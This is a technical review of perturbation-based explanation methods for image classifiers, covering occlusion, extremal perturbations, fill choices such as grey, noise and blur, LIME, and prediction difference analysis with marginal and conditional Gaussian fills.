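# Extremal perturbations and in-distribution perturbation for explaining image classifiers

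## Attribution by removal, and the problem of dependent pixels

An image classifier is a program, usually a neural network, that takes a photograph and scores each label on a fixed list, such as "car" or "tractor". Perturbation methods explain a single result by changing part of the photograph, running the classifier again and comparing the scores. One product of this approach is an extremal perturbation, the smallest smooth-edged region of an image that on its own keeps the classifier's score at or above a chosen level. In-distribution perturbation is the broader aim of changing a photograph so that the result still resembles the photographs the classifier learned from. This is hard because the pixels of a photograph depend on one another, so removing some of them carelessly produces an image unlike any a camera would take.

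### Scores and attribution maps

Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, trained a standard classifier on 1.3 million labelled photographs from ImageNet, a public collection. For each new image, the classifier returned 1,000 probabilities, one per class, adding up to 1. The network first computes a raw number for each class, called the class score or logit, which can take any value. The softmax function then turns these scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each and dividing by the sum over all classes. The probability of "car" can therefore fall because the score for "car" has dropped or because another class's score has risen.

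An attribution map shows how much each pixel contributed to a classifier's output, usually as a heatmap over the photograph (Abhishek and Kamath, 2022, *Attribution-based XAI Methods in Computer Vision*). A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has more than 150,000 input values, too many for anyone to work out their contributions by hand. The maps are most useful where a classifier may have learned a shortcut. *Real Time Image Saliency for Black Box Classifiers* (Dabkowski and Gal, 2017) gives the example of a dataset in which "polar bear" is the only class with snow in its pictures. A classifier could label every bear correctly by detecting snow. Its perfect accuracy would not reveal the shortcut, but an attribution map would, by highlighting the snow instead of the bear.

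Zeiler and Fergus made some of the earliest maps by removal. They covered part of an image with a grey square, ran the classifier, recorded the probability of the correct class, then moved the square and repeated the process. *A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2016) describes the square moving in fixed steps from left to right and top to bottom, with the changes at all its positions forming the heatmap. In a photograph of a Pomeranian with a ball, covering the dog's face sharply reduced the probability of "pomeranian", and "tennis ball" became the most probable label. In a photograph of a car, the output was most sensitive to the wheel, although the strongest feature inside the network responded to some text on the bodywork.

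### The removal formula

Dabkowski and Gal write removal as a blend of two images. With x for the original photograph, a for the fill (whatever goes in place of the removed pixels), m for the mask and ⊙ for multiplication pixel by pixel, the perturbed image is

x′ = m ⊙ x + (1 − m) ⊙ a

The mask m is an array the size of the image. A value of 1 keeps the original pixel, and a value of 0 replaces it with the fill. Many methods allow values in between, so that at 0.5 a pixel is half original and half fill. For the grey square, m is 0 inside the square and 1 everywhere else, and the fill a is plain grey. *Discriminative Feature Attributions* (Bhalla, Srinivas and Lakkaraju, 2023) uses the same formula but draws the fill from a probability distribution and averages the change in the output over the draws.

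To apply the formula, one must choose which region to remove, what to fill it with, and which quantity to compare before and after. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Explaining by Removing*, sort 26 published methods by much the same choices: how a method removes features, which model behaviour it examines, and how it combines the results of many removals into one explanation.

The choice of regions largely determines how many times the classifier must run. If an image consists of 50 pieces, removing them one at a time takes 50 runs, plus one on the intact image. Trying every combination would take 2⁵⁰ runs, about a quadrillion. Methods that use combinations therefore sample masks at random, as Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018) do in *RISE*, or search for a single good mask.

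The measured effect of removing part of an image depends on which model output is compared. Take a side view of a car with a grey square over its front wheel, and suppose (the figures are invented) that the probability of "car" is 0.92 for the intact photograph and 0.61 with the square in place. The simplest score for the wheel is the difference, 0.31. Covert and colleagues note that a method can instead use log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p). A fall from 0.99 to 0.95 is smaller than a fall from 0.60 to 0.50 in probability, but about four times as large in log-odds, so the choice matters for any comparison between photographs. *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey by Sarpong and Commey (2026), uses the raw class score, which can give a different result again. If the grey square raises the score for "tractor", the probability of "car" falls even if the class score for "car" is unchanged.

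### Preservation and deletion

A square of fixed size will rarely match the part of an image that matters. Fong and Vedaldi (2017), in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*, search for the region instead, and they set the search up in two ways, which they describe as games. The deletion game is a search for the smallest region whose removal makes the score drop sharply. The preservation game is a search for the smallest region that keeps the score high when everything else is gone. For deletion they look for the mask that minimises

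λ‖1 − m‖₁ + f_c(x′)

Here f_c(x′) is the score of class c for the perturbed image, ‖1 − m‖₁ is the total amount of the photograph the mask removes, and λ sets the penalty for each removed pixel. For preservation they minimise λ‖m‖₁ − f_c(x′), which penalises the pixels that stay and rewards a high score. Fong, Patrick and Vedaldi (2019), in *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks*, later adapted both games to extremal perturbations.

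The two searches need not find the same region. Dabkowski and Gal ran both on a picture of seals, using Fong and Vedaldi's optimisation procedure. The smallest sufficient region was tiny and contained parts of one seal's face, with whiskers. The classifier was over 90% confident in "seal", though Dabkowski and Gal thought that even a person would find the animal hard to recognise. The smallest region whose removal prevented a confident classification was much larger. A single example cannot show how common such a gap is, but the photograph of the car shows why it can occur. A wheel and a strip of bodywork may be enough for recognition, so preventing recognition means removing the wheels, the windows, the headlights and whatever else identifies the car.

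Researchers who compare maps usually report one of two metrics. The deletion metric, which Petsiuk and colleagues proposed, is the area under the curve of the class probability as pixels are removed from most to least important according to the map. A lower area is better. Localisation error is the share of images on which a box drawn from the map overlaps the labelled object's box by less than half, where overlap is the area the boxes share divided by the total area they cover.

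### Why neighbouring pixels depend on one another

Choosing each pixel's colour independently and at random would almost always produce static. Photographs are a tiny, very orderly fraction of all possible pixel arrangements. In statistics, the source of the training images is called the data distribution. It gives a car on a road a reasonable probability and static almost none. An image is in-distribution if it could plausibly have come from that source, and off-distribution otherwise.

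Pixels are dependent when knowing some of them narrows down what the others can be. *Cloud Diffusion Part 1* (2025) attributes this to the big blocks of colour in scenes, which mean that a pixel a few steps away from a bright patch of sky is probably bright sky too. It reports that correlation is highest between adjacent pixels and falls off with distance at roughly the same rate in every direction. *DNNs, Dataset Statistics, and Correlation Functions* (2025) recounts how Ruderman traced such patterns to objects. He averaged the squared difference between pairs of pixels a given distance apart, where a small value makes it likely that the two pixels belong to the same object. In his account, pixels inside one object are almost uniformly correlated, while those in different objects are uncorrelated.

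That last part is an idealisation. Cars stand on roads, and a classifier can use this. Petsiuk and colleagues mention the road as a possible cause of the label "car". Correlation between pairs of pixels also leaves out most of the structure that a classifier uses. A wheel arch above a hidden patch makes it likely that the patch contains a tyre, and one visible wheel makes a second likely at about the same height, whatever the brightness of any one pixel.

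*Interpretable Machine Learning* (Molnar, Casalicchio and Bischl, 2020) divides the problems caused by dependent inputs of any kind into extrapolation and attribution. Its typical case is a table of data in which an analyst shuffles one column to see how much a model relies on it. Shuffling breaks the link between that column and the rest, so a table of patients may then contain a newborn who weighs 80 kilograms. The same two problems arise with photographs, and together they form the dependence problem. Extrapolation means querying the classifier on combinations of pixels that its training never covered. The attribution problem, which this report calls ambiguous credit, is that there is no unique way to divide importance among pixels that carry the same information.

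### Extrapolation

Almost no photographs of cars have a flat grey square in place of the front wheel, so training did not determine how the classifier should respond to one. The square also adds sharp edges and a uniform surface to the image. The drop of 0.31 in the invented example therefore combines the effect of removing the wheel with the effect of adding the square, and subtracting one score from the other cannot separate them.

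The error can go in either direction. Bhalla and colleagues describe a classifier that tells cows from camels, and a photograph in which only the camel's hump and the sand matter to it. Painting the sky a uniform colour should not affect the prediction, but the painted image may be off-distribution, and the prediction may then change drastically and make the sky appear important. A fill can also add evidence. Dabkowski and Gal point out that a green patch may suggest grass and so raise the probability of classes that often appear with grass, such as giraffes. Petsiuk and colleagues warn that the outline can also mislead the classifier, since an oval piece of image on a blank canvas may be classified as "balloon". These examples describe what could happen, not how often it does, but they establish that a change in score is ambiguous until one knows how the classifier responds to the fill.

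Fong and Vedaldi accept that a classifier's response to a grey square is still a fact about the classifier. They call such artifacts informative because these explain part of the network's behaviour. But they want to explain the network under normal operating conditions, where such images have negligible probability. A map built on these images describes how the classifier behaves in a situation it will almost never face.

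Bhalla and colleagues see two remedies. The first is to fill in the removed pixels so that the image stays natural, which in practice requires a large generative model that may have its own biases. The second is to adapt the classifier so that erasing irrelevant pixels no longer affects its predictions.

### Ambiguous credit

Now suppose the photograph shows a passer-by standing in front of the wheel. The image is ordinary, so the classifier doesn't have to extrapolate. It will probably still return "car" with nearly the same probability, because the doors, windows and back wheel show what the object is. Petsiuk and colleagues write that a good classifier can usually fill in missing details "quite remarkably" from the surrounding regions.

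Whether the front wheel was important depends on how one measures importance. Covert and colleagues list two simple rules among the many in use. The first scores a region as the output for the whole image minus the output without that region. The second scores it as the output for that region alone minus the output for an image with everything removed. If the wheel and the rest of the car each suffice for recognition, the first rule gives both a score near zero, and the second gives both a high score. Both results are calculated correctly, but the rules treat duplicated information differently. Compromises such as Shapley values, a rule from game theory, divide the credit among the regions, but they too depend on a decision about what counts as fair.

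The bias can run in an unexpected direction. Molnar and colleagues report that in random forests, which combine many decision trees, correlated features tend to receive higher importance even though each is partly redundant. Sarpong and Commey conclude from cases like these that "there is no assumption-free feature-attribution method."

### Marginal and conditional fill

The choice of fill connects the two difficulties. A marginal fill is drawn from the training data without regard to the pixels that remain. For the hidden wheel, it might be a patch from the same position in another photograph, such as a piece of lawn or part of a dog's ear. A car with such a patch in place of its wheel is generally unrealistic even though the patch itself is real, so the classifier still has to extrapolate. A conditional fill is drawn from what is likely given the remaining pixels. With a wheel arch above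 and a road below, that will nearly always be another wheel, perhaps with a different rim. With either kind, one usually draws many fills and averages the resulting scores. Pixels are dependent, and Sarpong and Commey note that the two averages agree in general only when the features are independent.

Covert and colleagues argue that averaging over conditional fills is the only form of removal consistent with the standard axioms of probability. They concede that it is hard to compute, because it requires knowing which hidden pixels are likely given any set of visible ones. Molnar and colleagues raise a different concern about the equivalent step for tables, where analysts shuffle values only among rows that are alike in other respects. They argue that this changes what the result means and, in the worst case, can break the method. The two positions are compatible, because a conditional average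 is a sound estimate of what the classifier would output from the visible pixels alone but doesn't measure how heavily the classifier relies on the hidden ones. In the photograph of the car, a good conditional fill puts a wheel back where the wheel was, so the score barely moves and the map marks the wheel as unimportant, even if the classifier would recognise a car from the wheel alone.

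## Replacing pixels with a constant colour, noise or blur

Unlike conditional fills, fixed fills don't require a model of what photographs look like. Fong and Vedaldi define three: a constant colour, random noise and a blurred copy of the photograph. Ideally, a fill would imitate a change that could happen in front of the camera, but the researchers have no access to the process that produced the image, so they use these three instead. The fills differ in what they erase, what they leave behind and what they add.

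### Flat colours

A common choice is the average colour of the training set. For ImageNet this is a slightly warm grey (red 124, green 116, blue 104, out of 255). Software often subtracts this colour from an image before passing it to the classifier, which turns the grey into zeros. "Zero fill" is therefore ambiguous. It means grey in *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models* (Agarwal and Nguyen, 2019) and black in *Hide and Seek* (Tokas, Nair and colleagues, 2026).

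A flat fill erases all colour, texture and edges inside the mask but leaves the outline of the removed region. Like the grey square, it also adds sharp edges and a uniform surface. In one example from *On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI*, a 2025 study of remote-sensing images, a black rectangle covers part of some farmland. The score for "agricultural land" rose from 0.90 to 0.99, which, taken at face value, would mean that the hidden farmland had been evidence against that label.

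A flat fill also changes the image less when it is close to the colour it replaces. Painting a black tyre black alters very little, so the tyre gets a low score whether or not the classifier relies on it. *On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI* (2026), a study of flood detection from radar images, repeats this warning from Sturmfels and colleagues. Tokas and colleagues offer both black and white fills, so that light and dark objects can each be given a contrasting colour.

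Unlike photographs, some kinds of image have a value that means "nothing here", so a constant fill is ordinary in them. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) examines maps of silicon wafers, in which each position records the state of one chip and zero marks the background. Setting a position to zero therefore gives it a value that appears in the classifier's training data.

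### Noise

For the noise fill, Fong and Vedaldi draw each pixel's value independently from a Gaussian distribution. If the noise fully replaces the original pixels, only the outline of the masked region survives. The noise adds a sharp change of brightness at almost every pixel. Because the values are independent, it also removes the dependence between neighbouring pixels found in photographs.

Tokas and colleagues use mild noise for a different reason. Even a plain wall has some grain in a photograph, so a perfectly flat patch looks unnatural. They also try blurring the noise to get a smooth patch with no trace of the original. However, their settings average independent noise over such a wide area that its typical variation shrinks from 20 brightness levels to about 0.3, which is practically a flat colour again and loses most of the benefit.

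A computer searching for the mask can also exploit hard contrasts to create artifacts. Fong and Vedaldi found that this happens more easily with constant and noise fills than with blur. In a photograph of a maypole, a search with a constant fill cut the probability of "maypole" from 0.96 to zero by adding sharp marks to the sky while leaving the pole in place. Dabkowski and Gal point out that with a blurred fill, the mask can only add blur in selected places, so it is much less able to create misleading detail.

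### Blur

Gaussian blur replaces each pixel with a weighted average of the pixels around it. For a photograph x, the blurred value at position u is

B(u) = Σᵥ g(u − v) x(v), where g(d) = exp(−‖d‖² / 2σ²) / (2πσ²)

Here v runs over all positions in the image, and the weights g add up to 1, or very nearly 1 on a pixel grid. The number σ sets the width of the blur in pixels. Fong and Vedaldi use σ = 10, and Tokas and colleagues use σ = 20.

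Because the weights add up to 1, a large area of one colour keeps that colour. Fine detail disappears because light and dark pixels are averaged together. For smoothly alternating light and dark stripes that repeat every P pixels, blurring multiplies the contrast by exp(−2π²σ²/P²). With σ = 10, the stripes keep less than 1% of their contrast when P is 20, 45% when P is 50, and 82% when P is 100. In a photograph 224 pixels wide, this blur would remove the spokes of a car's wheel and the tread of its tyre, but a large wheel would remain as a soft dark disc under the car.

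Tokas and colleagues blur the whole photograph before pasting the blurred version into the masked region, so pixels just inside the mask's border also contain some colour information from just outside it. The image changes visibly from sharp to smooth at the border, but the colours on either side usually match better than they would with grey.

Blurring can leave features that still support the prediction. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing* suggests that on the wafer maps, filling pixels with their blurred neighbours may leave enough of a defect for the classifier to remain confident. An attribution map that marks the defect precisely may then look wrong, because blurring the marked pixels hardly lowers the score.

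### The scale-space argument

In *Attribution in Scale and Space*, Xu, Venugopalan and Sundararajan (2020) give a theoretical reason to prefer blur. If a fill adds evidence, a change in score could come from either what was added or what was removed, so they look for a perturbation that can destroy features but never create them.

Scale-space theory studies an image together with all its progressively blurrier versions. Its causality axiom requires that, as blur increases, brightness never rises at a local maximum and never falls at a local minimum. Edges and textures correspond to these maxima and minima, so under this axiom blurring can only make them fade.

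Gaussian blur satisfies the axiom because it spreads brightness in the way that heat spreads through a metal plate. With t = 2σ², it follows the diffusion equation

∂L/∂t = ¼ ∇²L

The term ∇²L measures how a point compares with its immediate surroundings. It is negative or zero at a peak and positive or zero at a hollow, so blurring lowers peaks and fills hollows. Xu and colleagues also cite Lindeberg's theorem that, among blurs that apply the same weights everywhere, the Gaussian is the only one that satisfies causality, treats the directions symmetrically, varies continuously with t and makes two successive blurs equal to one larger blur. Fading an image into noise violates causality because the noise adds new peaks. In one photograph of a starfish, an attribution method that started from noise highlighted spurious spots outside the animal.

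The theorem applies to a blur of equal width across the whole image, but a mask blurs only part of it. Suppose a black tyre (brightness 0) meets a white wing (brightness 1) along a straight edge, and the mask blurs part of the tyre but stops 5 pixels short of the edge. With σ = 10, brightness just inside the blurred region rises to about 0.31, because the average there includes some of the wing. The next 5 pixels stay black. This creates a new brightness peak, a pale band separated from the wing by a black strip, which appears in neither the original nor a fully blurred copy. Even without a new peak, the photograph would contain a soft patch whose shape follows the mask rather than the camera's focus.

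Causality also guarantees only that blurring creates no new structure in the image's brightness. Blurring can still make a wrong class more probable. Xu and colleagues started from a fully blurred photograph, sharpened it step by step and recorded the last wrong label before the classifier predicted the correct one. For lemons this was most often "ping pong ball", because the blur had destroyed the texture of the peel.

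Xu and colleagues used 50 photographs from each of 100 classes and measured how far the last wrong label was from the true one in WordNet, a tree of related concepts. The average distance was 8.59 steps for blur and 9.17 for a path that started from noise, which they take as evidence that blur is the more natural perturbation. The gap is small, and their significance test supports only a difference of more than 0.25 steps. They describe their method as a best effort.

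Their comparison of maps for a photograph of a baboon shows that the map depends on the starting image. With a greyscale copy, which lacks only colour, the map highlighted the animal's pink face and bottom. With a blurred copy, it highlighted the shape of the head and limbs. A perturbation can reveal the importance only of what it removes, and blur leaves most of the colour in place.

### Four fills on 1,000 photographs of birds

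Agarwal and Nguyen measured how well different fills hide an object. They took 1,000 photographs of birds, used a segmentation network to find each bird's pixels, and replaced those pixels in four ways: with blur, grey, noise, or the output of an inpainter, a generative model that fills a hole with plausible content. Inception-v3, a standard classifier, then labelled the edited photographs. The table also gives two measures of how closely each edited photograph resembles the original. MS-SSIM compares structure at several scales and equals 1 for identical images. LPIPS measures the distance between the two images' internal features in a neural network and equals 0 for identical images.

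| What replaces the bird | Classified correctly | MS-SSIM | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (original photograph) | 92.3% | 1.000 | 0.000 |
| Blur | 26.4% | 0.941 | 2.423 |
| Grey | 13.3% | 0.731 | 3.186 |
| Inpainting | 8.9% | 0.707 | 3.208 |
| Noise | 4.4% | 0.692 | 3.639 |

More than a quarter of the birds remained recognisable after blurring, which is consistent with blur preserving colour and coarse shape. Grey removes both inside the mask, but the mask followed the bird's outline, so a grey silhouette remained. The background may also help, since some species usually appear on water and others on branches. Agarwal and Nguyen describe blurred and greyed objects as three times more recognisable than inpainted ones. That ratio is correct for blur, but for grey it is 1.5.

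Noise lowered accuracy the most, although a bird-shaped patch of static is the least natural of the four results. Accuracy therefore does not measure realism, since it falls both when a fill hides the bird and when the fill adds evidence for another class. The two similarity scores do not measure realism either, because they compare each edited image with its own original rather than with photographs in general.

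Blur can fail to remove the evidence even when it covers the whole image. Agarwal and Nguyen took 2,000 photographs that the classifier had labelled correctly and blurred the whole of each one with σ = 10. The average probability of the correct class was still 0.32, compared with 0.001 for a random guess among 1,000 classes. This average may combine photographs that became unrecognisable with others that the blur barely affected. For those barely affected, no mask can bring the score near zero if this blur is the fill.

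Other fills are not neutral when they cover the whole image. In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025) found that a classifier confidently predicted particular classes for images made only of fill, for most types of fill they tried. They also compared eleven fills by how well each removes information, measured by the drop in the classifier's raw class scores, and by how far each moves the image from the nearest training image in the network's internal features. None did well on both. The fills that removed information most effectively also moved images furthest from the training data.

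Picard and colleagues respond by computing a fill for each classifier, an image that brings the inputs to the network's last layer as close to zero as possible. This fill achieves a better balance on their two measures. Part of that improvement results from the design, because both measures depend on the internal activity that the computation suppresses. The images vary greatly between classifiers, so a fill computed for one may not be blank for another.

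### LIME and its grey samples

A fill has a larger effect when a method removes many regions at once. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced a widely used method of this kind, LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), in *Why Should I Trust You?*. *What Does LIME Really See in Images?* (Garreau and Mardaoui, 2021) describes the image version step by step.

LIME first divides the photograph into superpixels, which are patches of similar colour, usually 50 to 100 of them. It then tosses a fair coin for each superpixel to decide whether to keep it or replace it with a fill. Repeating this, by default 1,000 times, produces a set of altered photographs. The classifier scores each one, and LIME fits a linear model that predicts the score from the list of superpixels present. It chooses the coefficients β that minimise

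Σᵢ πᵢ (yᵢ − β₀ − Σⱼ βⱼ zᵢⱼ)² + λ‖β‖²

In this formula, yᵢ is the classifier's score for altered photograph i, and zᵢⱼ is 1 if superpixel j is present and 0 otherwise. The weight πᵢ is larger for photographs that keep more of the original. The coefficient βⱼ is the attribution for superpixel j, and the last term keeps these coefficients small. LIME usually displays the five superpixels with the highest coefficients.

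In Garreau and Mardaoui's analysis, if the weights are all equal and the number of samples is large, the coefficient is the average score with the superpixel present minus the average score with it absent. They note that it can be near zero for an important superpixel if the fill resembles what was already there. They also analyse a simple detector that fires only when every part of a shape is visible. If the shape spans p superpixels, the coefficient for each is about 1/2^(p−1), or a sixteenth when the shape spans five.

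LIME chooses which superpixels to remove by coin toss, so most of its samples look very different from ordinary photographs. With 50 superpixels, about 25 are missing from a typical sample, and the chance that ten or fewer are missing is roughly one in 80,000. Weighting the samples by their similarity to the original image cannot correct for this, because almost none are mildly altered, and at the default setting a sample with half its superpixels missing still has a weight of about 0.5.

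By default, LIME fills each removed superpixel with that superpixel's average colour. This produces a mosaic that, like blur, keeps the coarse layout. Users can choose one fixed colour instead, which is how *When Superpixels Fail on Documents* (2026) describes the method. Agarwal and Nguyen tested a version that uses grey. In one photograph of a freight car, greying out parts of the background cut the probability of "freight car" from 0.832 to 0.003, although the car was still in view.

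To see how the classifier interpreted such images, they ran LIME on 200 photographs with 500 samples each. The classifier gave about 20.5% of the 100,000 grey samples one of three labels: "jigsaw puzzle", "maze" or "hen-of-the-wood", a frilly mushroom. If all 1,000 labels were equally common, three would account for 0.3%. When an inpainter filled the same kinds of gaps, the labels were spread almost evenly.

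This matters because the linear model can learn only from differences between scores. For a photograph of a kuvasz, a large white dog, the classifier labelled four of five grey samples "paper towel" and gave the correct breed a probability near zero whichever parts were missing. The linear model therefore had little variation to fit, and its maps changed with the random choice of masks.

### A grey patch on the background

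A single patch disturbs the image much less but still has a measurable effect. Agarwal and Nguyen slid a 53×53-pixel grey square across 1,000 ImageNet photographs. When the square lay outside the box around the labelled object, it changed the probability of the correct class by 0.09 on average. When they filled the square with inpainted content instead, the average change was 0.04. In a photograph of a nail, the grey square lowered the score even when it was far from the nail, and the attribution map showed a large blob around the nail.

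The difference of 0.05 does not directly measure the error caused by grey. Some background pixels are real evidence, as the road is for a car, so hiding them should change the score. While 0.09 could overstate how much the classifier relies on the background, 0.04 could understate it because an inpainter may paint the road back in.

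## Sampling replacement pixels from the training data

Prediction difference analysis replaces a patch of the photograph with several alternatives in turn and averages the classifier's output over them. The alternatives come from other photographs or from a statistical model fitted to photographs. Robnik-Šikonja and Kononenko proposed the method for classifiers in general in 2008. *Visualizing Deep Neural Network Decisions* (Zintgraf, Cohen and colleagues, 2017) adapted it to images and neural networks.

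### Averaging over possible values

Robnik-Šikonja and Kononenko wanted to estimate what a classifier would output if one of its inputs were unknown. They suggested three ways to do this. One is to mark the input as unknown, which few classifiers allow. Another is to train the classifier again without that input, which is not feasible for a large network and thousands of pixels. The third is to simulate the missing input by averaging over the values it could have had:

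p(c | x₋ᵢ) = Σ p(xᵢ | x₋ᵢ) p(c | x₋ᵢ, xᵢ)

Here xᵢ is the hidden input, x₋ᵢ is the rest of the image and c is the class. The sum runs over all possible values of xᵢ and weights the classifier's probability of c for each value by p(xᵢ | x₋ᵢ), the probability of that value given the rest of the image. Suppose the classifier gives "car" a probability of 0.9 for the intact photograph. If half of the likely replacements for a patch leave that probability at 0.9 and the other half reduce it to 0.3, the average is 0.6.

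The method then compares the two probabilities through their odds, p/(1 − p). The patch's score, which Zintgraf and colleagues call the weight of evidence, is

WE = log₂ odds(c | x) − log₂ odds(c | x₋ᵢ)

If hiding a patch lowers the class's probability from 0.9 to 0.6, the odds fall from 9:1 to 1.5:1, a factor of six. The patch's score is the difference between the base-2 logarithms of these odds, 3.17 and 0.58, or about 2.58 bits. A negative score means the class becomes more probable when the patch is hidden. In a photograph of a cockatoo, the bird's face had positive scores and parts of its body had negative ones. Zintgraf and colleagues think the classifier probably took the body as evidence for "white wolf", its second choice.

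The log odds are infinite at probabilities of 0 and 1, so the method first replaces each probability p with (pN + 1)/(N + K), where N is the number of training images and K the number of classes. For ImageNet's 1.3 million images and 1,000 classes, a probability of 1 becomes about 0.9992, which limits the log odds to about 10.3 bits.

### Marginal and conditional patches

The 2008 method treats the hidden input as independent of the others, so it uses p(xᵢ), a marginal fill, in place of p(xᵢ | x₋ᵢ). For photographs, Zintgraf and colleagues implement this by copying the patch at the same location from other images, though they consider it a very crude approximation. An earlier version of their work, *A New Method to Visualize Deep Neural Networks* (Zintgraf, Cohen and Welling, 2016), gives the example that a red pixel is unlikely to appear suddenly in a clear blue sky.

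Zintgraf and colleagues simplify the conditional fill by assuming that a pixel depends mainly on a small neighbourhood and that this dependence is the same everywhere in the image. They can therefore fit one model to small squares cut from many photographs and use it at every position. The model is a multivariate Gaussian, a bell curve in many dimensions, defined by only the average of each value and the covariance of each pair of values. They estimated these from about 25,000 ImageNet patches. Covert and colleagues class the result as an approximation to sampling from the full conditional distribution.

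A hypothetical example with two neighbouring pixels shows the difference between the fills. Brightness runs from 0 (black) to 1 (white). Each pixel has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.2, and the correlation between them is 0.95. One pixel is hidden, and the other, on the door of a white car, has a brightness of 0.9.

The marginal fill ignores the neighbour. Its draws centre on 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.2, so about two-thirds of them fall between 0.3 and 0.7, and most would put a grey dot on the white door. For the conditional fill, the Gaussian gives

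mean = 0.5 + 0.95 × (0.9 − 0.5) = 0.88

standard deviation = 0.2 × √(1 − 0.95²) ≈ 0.062

About two-thirds of these draws fall between 0.82 and 0.94. If the hidden pixel was also white, the conditional fill hardly changes the photograph, and the classifier's output should stay about the same. If the hidden pixel was in the dark gap at the edge of the door, the fill covers the gap and the output may change.

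For a full patch, the same calculation uses matrices. With h for the hidden values and k for the known ones around them, the conditional distribution has

mean = μₕ + Σₕₖ Σₖₖ⁻¹ (xₖ − μₖ)

covariance = Σₕₕ − Σₕₖ Σₖₖ⁻¹ Σₖₕ

The vector μ contains the averages, and the matrix Σ contains the covariances. The known pixels xₖ shift the mean but do not appear in the second formula, so the Gaussian produces the same amount of variation in every patch, whether the surroundings are smooth sky or dense leaves.

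The assumption that position doesn't matter is less suitable for some medical images. Zintgraf and colleagues also explained a classifier for brain scans from 100 HIV patients and 70 healthy people. Software had aligned the scans to a standard shape, so a given position corresponds to roughly the same part of the brain in every scan. When they made the fill depend on position as well, they found the maps slightly easier to interpret. The classifier was only 69.3% accurate, and they claim no medical validity for the results.

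### Moving the patch across the photograph

For photographs, Zintgraf and colleagues use a patch 10 pixels wide, a surrounding square 14 pixels wide and ten samples. The algorithm runs as follows:

1. Take a 10×10 patch and the 14×14 square around it, which leaves a ring of known pixels two pixels wide.
2. Draw ten replacements for the patch from the Gaussian, given the colours in the ring.
3. Paste each replacement into a copy of the photograph, run the classifier and average the ten probabilities of the chosen class.
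4. Compute the weight of evidence from this average and add it to the running total of each pixel in the patch.
5. Move the patch by one pixel and repeat. When the patch has visited every position, divide each pixel's total by the number of patches that contained it.

With three colour values per pixel, the Gaussian describes 588 values, of which 300 are hidden and 288 are known. A photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 46,225 patch positions, and the classifier runs ten times for each, or 462,250 times in total. Each pixel belongs to 100 overlapping patches, except near the border.

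On a graphics processor, one image took an average of 20 minutes with AlexNet, 30 with GoogLeNet and 70 with VGG, three standard ImageNet classifiers of the time. The 2016 version used 20 samples and took half an hour, one hour and five hours, respectively. Zintgraf and colleagues then settled on ten samples after seeing no significant difference with more. Later versions save time by treating each superpixel as a single feature, according to *Contextual Prediction Difference Analysis for Explaining Individual Image Classifications* (2019).

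The size of the patch affects what the map shows. Hiding a single pixel measurably changed the output, though Zintgraf and colleagues had expected it to make no difference. Maps made with such small patches were hard to interpret as evidence for or against a class, while very large patches gave blurry maps. In the single-pixel maps, the top 5% of pixels lay mostly along the outlines of objects. The two-pixel example suggests that this is because pixels on an outline are hard to predict from their neighbours.

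Even a patch of 10 by 10 pixels covers only 0.2% of the photograph, so in a close view of a car, the method replaces part of the tyre but never the whole wheel.

### Relevant and hard to predict

Zintgraf and colleagues note that, with conditional sampling, a pixel gets a high score only if it is relevant to the class and hard to predict from its neighbours. A patch in the middle of a black tyre fails the second condition because the pixels around it are black too. They regard this as an improvement over the marginal fill because predictable pixels are redundant, but this leaves open whether redundant pixels deserve less credit.

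A patch's score also includes what the patch contributes only in combination with other pixels, not just what it contributes by itself. *Unifying Feature-Based Explanations with Functional ANOVA and Cooperative Game Theory* (2024) classifies this score as a "full joint effect".

The evidence that conditional sampling gives better maps consists of a few images. For photographs of an ostrich and a saxophone, the conditional maps concentrate more closely on the object, while the marginal maps give importance to pixels that are easy to predict from their surroundings. Zintgraf and colleagues chose their examples from a small set to show a range of behaviour, and they describe them as quite representative. They also show maps for 34 randomly chosen images, but they compare these with gradient maps, which measure how sensitive the class score is to tiny changes in each pixel, rather than with marginal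 maps.

They report no quantitative test of the two fills. A tighter map is not necessarily more accurate, because conditional sampling lowers the scores of predictable background whether or not the classifier relies on it, and so would tend to produce maps centred on the object.

### Problems with a local Gaussian

Zhou and Kainz (2018), in *Efficient Image Evidence Analysis of CNN Classification Results*, object that the conditional fill ignores the wider context, that a Gaussian models natural images poorly, and that ten samples are too few.

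The ring is only two pixels wide, too narrow to show whether a black object is a tyre or an umbrella. If a patch could plausibly contain either a white door or a dark window, the fitted Gaussian may centre on a grey that matches neither. The Gaussian also produces equal variation everywhere, so it tends to add too much texture to smooth areas and too little to detailed ones.

Conditioning on neighbouring pixels does not guarantee a realistic image, as one example in *Information-Theoretic Visual Explanation for Black-Box Classifiers* (Yi, Kim and colleagues, 2020) shows. The classifier VGG19 gave a photograph of a ptarmigan, a kind of grouse, a probability of 0.44 for the correct class. Replacing part of the bird with Gaussian samples reduced this to 0.19, but replacing part of the background reduced it to 0.16. In weight of evidence, the background would score 2.0 bits and the bird 1.7.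 Yi and colleagues conclude that editing the background lowered the probability because the edited image was off-distribution, not because the background was important.

It also complicates Zintgraf and colleagues' finding that AlexNet relied more on the sky than the other two networks did, which they inferred from a map of a balloon photograph. Sky is among the most predictable parts of a photograph, so an accurate conditional fill should leave it nearly unchanged and give it a score close to zero. The high score may mean that AlexNet is sensitive to the texture the Gaussian added.

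The number of samples matters because one unusual fill can change the average. Suppose nine fills leave the probability at 0.9 and the tenth reduces it to zero. The average is then 0.81 and the patch scores 1.1 bits, whereas it would have scored zero without the tenth fill. Averaging over overlapping patches removes some of this noise but may not remove all of it.

Zhou and Kainz avoid the sampling by using a single fill, the mean of the conditional Gaussian. To justify this, they replace the ordinary average of the probabilities with a normalised geometric mean. For a softmax output, this equals the softmax of the average class scores, so they can average before the softmax. A linear layer's output for the average input is exactly the average of its outputs, and for other layers this is approximately true if the inputs vary little from fill to fill. They repeat this argument back through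 the layers until they are averaging the fills themselves.

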